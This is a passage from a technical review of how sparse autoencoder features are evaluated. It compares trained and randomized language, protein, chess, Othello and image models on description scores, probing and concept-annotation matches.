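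For the largest model, scores for the trained network and the three randomized ones overlapped, while the version with noise inputs scored near chance. In the 70-million-parameter model, the randomized versions scored clearly lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that features in larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to describe. Their SAEs have 64 features per activation dimension, which gives 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest.

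The version with noise inputs fails even though its layers are fully trained, while random layers with stable embeddings do well. The description score therefore depends more on each token having a consistent vector than on what the layers learned.

Examples from the 6.9-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. At step 0, one feature is active on "papers", whether the word refers to academic papers, abrasive papers or vehicle documents. Another is active on "trainers", for both running shoes and training equipment. In a fully randomized copy, a feature in layer 20 responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. These features detect tokens, much as the features of the shuffled ESM-2 detected amino acids.

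Heap and colleagues also suggest why SAEs can find such features after many random layers. Suppose an embedding x is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D, so that x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse coefficients z, so an SAE can still look for them. The layers' nonlinear functions complicate this, but in small simulations they seemed to make the activations sparser, if anything.

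The description score is also a poor guide to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, very small SAEs with only four active features at a time reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones, but got similar description scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and their wording, and concluded that such choices dominate the variance in description scores. A small difference in score between a trained and a random network may therefore be weak evidence about either network.

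### Token detectors and abstract features

Heap and colleagues expected features of trained models to be more abstract, and looked for a way to measure this. They took the passages that activate a feature most strongly and computed the entropy of its activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of zero. One that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or three bits.

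Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the randomized models it was lower and did not rise with depth, but it was consistently high in the version with noise inputs, whose features respond to many tokens for no describable reason. High entropy therefore indicates abstraction only if the feature also has an accurate description. Some features of the largest trained model were active on many tokens and still fitted their descriptions. In the randomized networks, descriptions generally got worse as entropy rose.

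An average description score hides this difference because a token detector counts as much as an abstract feature. Heap and colleagues consider the entropy measure preliminary, and it has obvious gaps. For example, a feature for a technical concept with only one name would look like a token detector.

### Labelled concepts in Pythia-1B

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with labelled concepts in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on the same layer at step 0, before any training. The labels covered people's professions, product categories, sentiment, natural languages, programming languages and news topics.

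The main test was *sparse probing*, which picks the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then fits a probe to those features alone. SAEs on the trained model did much better than SAEs on the random model, which scored close to, or worse than, the same test on individual activations without an SAE. Probes that could use all the activations scored 94 percent on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one, so training removed 63 percent of the random model's error. The random model's high score is unsurprising, because a text's language or topic is often clear from its words alone.

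Two other tests remove features and observe what happens to probes:

- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a probe trained only on male professors and female nurses, which therefore confuses profession with gender. Removing the features for gender should make it better at recognizing professions.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features for one class, such as dentists, which should harm the probe for dentists but not the probes for other professions.

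The trained model did better at removing spurious correlations, but the random model did better at targeted perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues warn against giving the second result much weight, because the test measures changes in accuracy and probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. This objection is fair, but they acknowledge that it also applies to spurious correlation removal, so sparse probing is the more convincing evidence.

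Description scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues note that their scoring method, in which the judge decides whether a passage activates the feature at all, differs from the one Heap and colleagues emphasize. This difference probably explains little, because Heap and colleagues also tried that method and found similar scores for trained and random models. The two studies mostly agree that description scores barely distinguish trained from random networks and that labelled concepts distinguish them more clearly.

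### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* decides how active each feature is, and the *decoder* contains the directions that the SAE adds up to reconstruct the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers kept the language model trained and restricted one of these parts:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values and the encoder learns how to use them.
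- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates a feature are random. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. The SAEs have 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time. Probing uses either the best feature or the best five features, and chance accuracy is 0.5. One version of the frozen decoder draws its random directions to match the spread of the model's activations.

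| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Freezing the decoder halves the variance explained but lowers the accuracy of the best single feature by only 0.052. With so many features to choose from, some will correlate with a broad concept such as sentiment by chance. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen SAE does this as well as the trained SAE, and its features get nearly the same description score (0.88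 compared with 0.90).

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on every task, and the headline figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder matched to activations does best at probing, and the soft-frozen decoder at editing and description. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons of single-feature probing and editing.

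The gains also look larger as shares of the remaining error. With one feature, full training removes 16 percent of the error left by the frozen decoder with unmatched directions, and with five features it removes 35 percent. Against the best frozen baseline in each of six combinations of model, layer and SAE, training still removes 17 to 42 percent of the five-feature error. Korznikov and colleagues describe these same gaps as 3 to 8 percent because they divide by the trained SAE's accuracy.

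### How random are the frozen features?

The soft-frozen decoder is not completely random, because training can move each direction within a permitted range of its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept's direction lying within that range of any starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the SAE must reconstruct activations without aligning its directions with concepts.

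But a direction does not have to match a concept perfectly to be useful. Let u be a feature's random starting direction and c the direction of some concept, at right angles to u, with both of length 1. The SAE can move the feature to

d = 0.8u + 0.6c

which has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value and 0.6 to the concept. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 is therefore substantial learning, and the soft-frozen SAE's good scores are no proof that it learned nothing.

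The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for matching features to expert concepts, because a match depends on when a feature is active and not on its direction in the decoder. If only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature activates. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features had description scores above 0.7, and full training reduced single-feature probing error by 23 percent and five-feature error by 44 percent. Training the SAE helps noticeably, even though random features do much better than chance.

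Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger criticism of reconstruction scores. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. An SAE that reconstructs activations well may therefore have no feature for a rare expert concept that the network represents.

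### Board positions as an answer key

Board games provide thousands of exact labels, so researchers can score SAEs without relying on descriptions. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, the 8-layer chess language model and Othello-GPT. The main comparison uses 768 concepts for chess and 128 for Othello, each a single fact about the board, such as "a white knight is on f3".

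They used two scores. *Coverage* finds the feature with the highest F1 for each fact and averages these values:

coverage = average over concepts g of max over features i of F1(fᵢ, g)

*Board reconstruction* first selects features that indicate a fact with a precision on 1,000 games of at least 0.95. It then predicts the positions in 1,000 other games by assuming a fact is true whenever one of its features is active, and computes the F1 of the predicted boards.

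The scores can differ a lot. Suppose ten features each respond to a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and to nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 for a single feature is 0.18, even though the ten together identify every such position.

The table gives the best score for each method, using activations from layer 6.

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
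|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Share of remaining error removed by training (SAE) | 42% | 85% | 34% | 95% |

The reconstruction score falls almost to zero when the network is random. This agrees with the board-state probe results, although those probes had a far higher baseline because their scores counted correctly predicted empty squares, which the reconstruction score excludes.

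Coverage is less convincing, especially for Othello. Discs of each colour occupy about 23.5 percent of squares on average, so a feature that was active in every position would have an F1 of about 0.38 for a typical fact. That is higher than the random network's 0.27 and not very far below the trained network's 0.52. Sparse features are active too rarely to reach 0.38 in this way, so the random network is a weak baseline here. The reconstruction score avoids this problem because it requires 0.95 precision.

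Karvonen and colleagues also scored SAEs on strategic concepts and found features that respond to pins or to a rook threatening a queen, regardless of where the pieces are. These features are closer to a chess expert's concepts than a knight's location is. But the published comparison with a random network covers only piece locations, so it is unknown what share of the strategic matches depends on training.

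### Why descriptions and annotations disagree

An SAE on a random language model can have an excellent description score, while an SAE on a shuffled protein model matched no Swiss-Prot domains at all. The difference lies mainly in what each score holds fixed. A description score starts with a feature and looks for words that fit it:

description score = average over features i of the accuracy of the description written for i

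To measure coverage, one starts with a concept and looks for a feature that fits it. A feature that detects the token "papers" gets a good description score, because the language model can describe it as a detector for "papers". But it adds nothing to coverage unless "papers" is in the concept vocabulary or coincides with a concept that is.

Some features in InterPLM's shuffled network would have been accurately described as "active on glycine" and would have scored well. They still would not count as kinase detectors, because the annotation specifies which residues belong to the kinase domain before anyone looks at the features. Similarly, a feature that detects the character "N" in chess notation is easy to describe, but it doesn't show which square a knight stands on ten moves later.

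Heap and colleagues explain the contrast with board games differently. They argue that concepts in language are rare and correspond to particular words, so even a random network passes on sparse, meaningful structure. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or correspond to any part of the notation. Their account explains where the token detectors come from, and the difference between the scores explains why these detectors do well on one kind of test but not another.

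Expert annotations can also be lenient. For example, an annotation of hydrophobic residues would match amino-acid features in a shuffled protein model. Researchers could make descriptions stricter by counting only features that respond to several different tokens or by rejecting descriptions that merely name a token.

### Random dictionaries with expert labels

The later tests with human labels randomize the SAE but keep the network trained. They suggest that random features match human labels less readily than they match descriptions, though they still match some labels.

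For images, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on four layers of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and compared them with completely untrained SAEs on the same layers. They looked at the images that activate rare features at different strengths. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This comparison has no scores, so it can't show how large the difference is.

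Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, supply scores for CLIP and another image network, DINOv2. Their vocabularies are attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and everyday objects. Because an SAE may split a concept among several features, they build a small group of features for each concept, adding one at a time as long as F1 improves. They then subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

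ΔMATCHScore = trained SAE's match − untrained SAE's match

The subtraction matters because a larger dictionary has more candidate features and so matches labels better even without training. Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Of the measures they tested, only the match with human labels and this image-pair test reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched more labels but often did worse on the image pairs, so some of their extra matches probably reflect attributes that merely occur together.

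In one medical study, even feature descriptions distinguished a learned dictionary from a random one. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used an SAE with 65,536 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find clinical concepts in the protocols of planned trials. One language model named the features, and a second was tested on whether it could use each name alone to pick out the passages that activate the feature. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed this test. Shen then fitted probes to predict a trial's outcome from SAE features. The share of a probe's features that could be named fell by roughly half when a random dictionary or individual neurons replaced the SAE. This gap is wider than the one between the average description scores of Korznikov and colleagues, which may be because Shen's pass mark was strict.

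Some researchers have applied the control to their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained SAE to detect a change in a language model's activations after fine-tuning. A dictionary of random directions with the same size and sparsity also detected the change, so the paper does not present it as evidence about SAE features. The paper tested only one random dictionary, which is enough to show that detecting the change does not require a trained dictionary, but not that any random dictionary would work.

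None of these results shows that trained features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues explicitly deny claiming this. Korznikov and colleagues call their paper a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and they recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap between them on each measure.

Reproducibility may be another way to tell learned features from accidental ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 from different random starts, and on average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Removing stable features worsened GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Word fragments appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable features. Some stable features just detect a single word, though, so stability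 is not evidence of an expert concept.

Simon and Zou's shuffled network shows that the matches to protein domains require a trained ESM-2, but not that they require a trained SAE. An SAE with a frozen encoder on the trained ESM-2 would test whether the SAE must be trained too. Even untrained SAEs match human labels on images to some extent, so such an SAE might well match some of the 143 protein concepts.
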